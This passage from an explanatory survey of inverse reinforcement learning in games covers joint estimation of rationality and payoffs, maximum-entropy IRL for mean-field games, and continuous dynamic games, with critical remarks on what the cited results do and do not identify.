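| 100,000 | 1.44 | 0.0024 |

An error proportional to 1/√N should fall by a factor of 3.2 over this range. The policy error falls by a factor of 2.9, but the reward error falls by a factor of only 1.7 and appears to level off. Liao and colleagues say the results confirm that the method is consistent and sample-efficient. The results support this well for predicting behaviour, but much less well for recovering rewards.

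### When the players' rationality is unknown

An observer rarely knows λ in advance. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) estimates it together with the payoffs. As with a single agent, behaviour depends only on the product λθ, so more data can't separate λ from θ.

Virk and colleagues therefore normalise θ by assuming that its length is a known number C. Their method solves the linear equations for the vector λθ by least squares, divides the length of that vector by C to get λ, and divides the vector by λ to get θ. For the ticket inspector, the first step gives (2, 1), which has length 2.24. With C = 1, the estimates are λ = 2.24 and θ = (0.89, 0.45).

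The solution is unique if the rank condition holds and at least one player favours some actions over others. A wrong C rescales both estimates but leaves the ratio of the fines at 2 to 1. The estimate of λ has little meaning on its own, since it depends on the unit the observer chose for the stakes. The method also assumes that both players are equally rational.

Virk and colleagues prove that the errors in θ and in 1/λ shrink in proportion to 1/√N, and their simulations closely match this rate. In games with ten actions per player, five features and 10,000 observations, the average error in θ was 0.124. Liao and colleagues' method had an error of 0.140 when it used the true λ of 0.5, 0.503 when it assumed λ = 1, and 1.045 when it assumed λ = 0.25.

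Most of the result of this comparison follows from arithmetic, although Virk and colleagues present it as strong support for estimating λ. The true θ had length 1, so an assumption that halves θ should produce an error of about 0.5, and one that doubles it an error of about 1. Their method was not given λ, but it was given the length of θ, which the other method was not. An observer therefore still needs one fact about scale from outside the data, such as a known fine in euros, and should choose whichever fact is easiest to find out.

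The method also extends to Markov games, where the normalisation applies to the weights of the action values. An observer is less likely to know the scale of action values than that of rewards, because action values also include the rewards that players expect later. In a simulated game with eight states, estimating the transition probabilities from the recordings barely increased the reward error.

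### Very large populations

A reward table over joint actions is impractical with thousands of agents. In a mean-field game, each agent instead responds only to the distribution m of agents over states, where m(s) is the share of agents in state s. No single agent can change m. A stationary mean-field equilibrium consists of a policy and a distribution m such that the policy is optimal given m, and m stays the same if every agent follows the policy.

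This creates a difficulty for IRL, because every change to the policy would normally change the crowd, and with it the rewards and transitions. Alkır, Saldı and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward*, avoid it by fixing m at the observed distribution m_D. The rewards and transition probabilities then depend only on one agent's state and action, as in an ordinary MDP. The observer looks for the policy with the highest causal entropy that matches the demonstrator's feature expectations and keeps the crowd at m_D:

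Σ m_D(s) π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a, m_D) = m_D(s′) for every s′, summed over s and a.

For a reward that is linear in the features, the resulting policy and m_D form an equilibrium under the demonstrator's true reward:

1. The learned policy has the same feature expectations as the demonstrator's, so it earns the same reward against the crowd m_D.
2. The demonstrator's policy is optimal against m_D, so the learned policy is too.
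3. The extra constraint ensures that m_D stays the same if everyone adopts the learned policy.

Anahtarci, Kariksiz and Saldi (2024), in *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games and GNEP Framework*, had used the same approach with discounted rewards. They explain that the observer should not let m vary along with the policy, because the features might then match under a different crowd, to which the demonstrator's optimality against m_D would not carry over. They also assume that the demonstrators choose optimally, so entropy is only the observer's rule for choosing among policies. *Kernel Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games* (2025) extended the discounted version to nonlinear rewards. An older method by Yang and colleagues also reduced the problem to a single agent, but only for populations that share a common reward.

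Alkır and colleagues measure success by the average reward per step over an unlimited time, which suits continuing tasks such as maintenance. Without discounting, soft value iteration loses the factor γ that makes it converge. For nonlinear rewards, they restore convergence by assuming that each next state s′ has at least some probability ξ(s′), whatever the current state and action, and that these minimum probabilities have a positive total. Subtracting them from the transition probabilities gives

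Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ [P(s′ | s, a, m_D) − ξ(s′)] V(s′), summed over s′,

where V is the soft state value, as before. The subtracted part is the same number for every state and action, so it does not affect the policy. The remaining probabilities sum to less than one, and their total plays the role of γ. Here r also contains an extra term for each state, a Lagrange multiplier that holds the crowd in place.

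One of their two tests concerns malware. Each computer has a severity level from 0 to 0.9. Its owner can repair it, which resets the level to 0, or do nothing, in which case the level stays the same or rises at random. The reward is

r = −0.1x − x m̄ − 0.4 × (1 for a repair, 0 otherwise),

where x is the computer's own level and m̄ is the population's average level, 0.317 in equilibrium. The demonstrators always repair at level 0.5 or above and never below it. The learned policy repairs 11% of the time at level 0.4, 86% at 0.5 and 98% at 0.6.

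This close match reveals little about the reward. Levels 0.4 and 0.5 are equally common in the observed crowd, so every computer at level 0.5 must repair. Otherwise, some would stay there and make that level more common. The same reasoning gives the repair probability at every other level. In this example, keeping the crowd at m_D therefore determines the policy, whatever the reward.

Fixing the crowd's average level m̄ also hides how agents respond to it. At m̄ = 0.317, the features x and x m̄ are proportional, so weights of −0.417 and 0 fit the data as well as the true weights of −0.1 and −1. If a new antivirus program cut the average level to 0.1, the penalty per unit of severity would fall to 0.2 under the true weights but stay at 0.417 under the alternative weights. Observing populations with different average levels could separate the two effects, much as watching Ana with a second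 companion did.

The other test used a nonlinear reward for customers who choose between two service providers and care about each provider's market share. The learned probabilities of staying or switching differed from the demonstrators' by at most 6.5 percentage points. Alkır and colleagues compare policies and crowd distributions in their tests, but they don't compare the learned rewards with the true ones.

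### Games of continuous motion

Merging vehicles have continuous positions and speeds, so their states and joint actions can't be listed. *Inverse Dynamic Games Based on Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Inga, Bischoff and colleagues, 2019) extends the maximum-entropy approach to games with continuous states and actions. It treats three kinds of players separately: those who cooperate efficiently, those in a Nash equilibrium who commit to a whole plan at the start, and those in a Nash equilibrium who keep reacting to the current state. For each kind, the paper gives results on when the estimated reward parameters are unbiased. It also demonstrates the methods in simulation.

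*Maximum-Entropy Multi-Agent Dynamic Games* (Mehr, Wang and Schwager, 2021) defines an equilibrium for noisy players that extends the single-agent maximum-entropy policy. If the dynamics are linear, the rewards quadratic and the disturbances Gaussian, a backward recursion known as a Riccati equation gives every player's policy exactly. Real driving is nonlinear, so an iterative version starts from a guess at every player's trajectory, approximates the game around those trajectories in linear-quadratic form, solves it, and repeats around the new trajectories. Mehr and colleagues then infer the players' rewards from noisy demonstrations. In a simulated collision-avoidance task and on recorded traffic, their method modelled the agents' rewards more accurately than standard methods that ignore the interaction. The method finds only a local solution, so if the initial guess has one car yielding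 to another, it may never find the equilibrium in which the other car yields.
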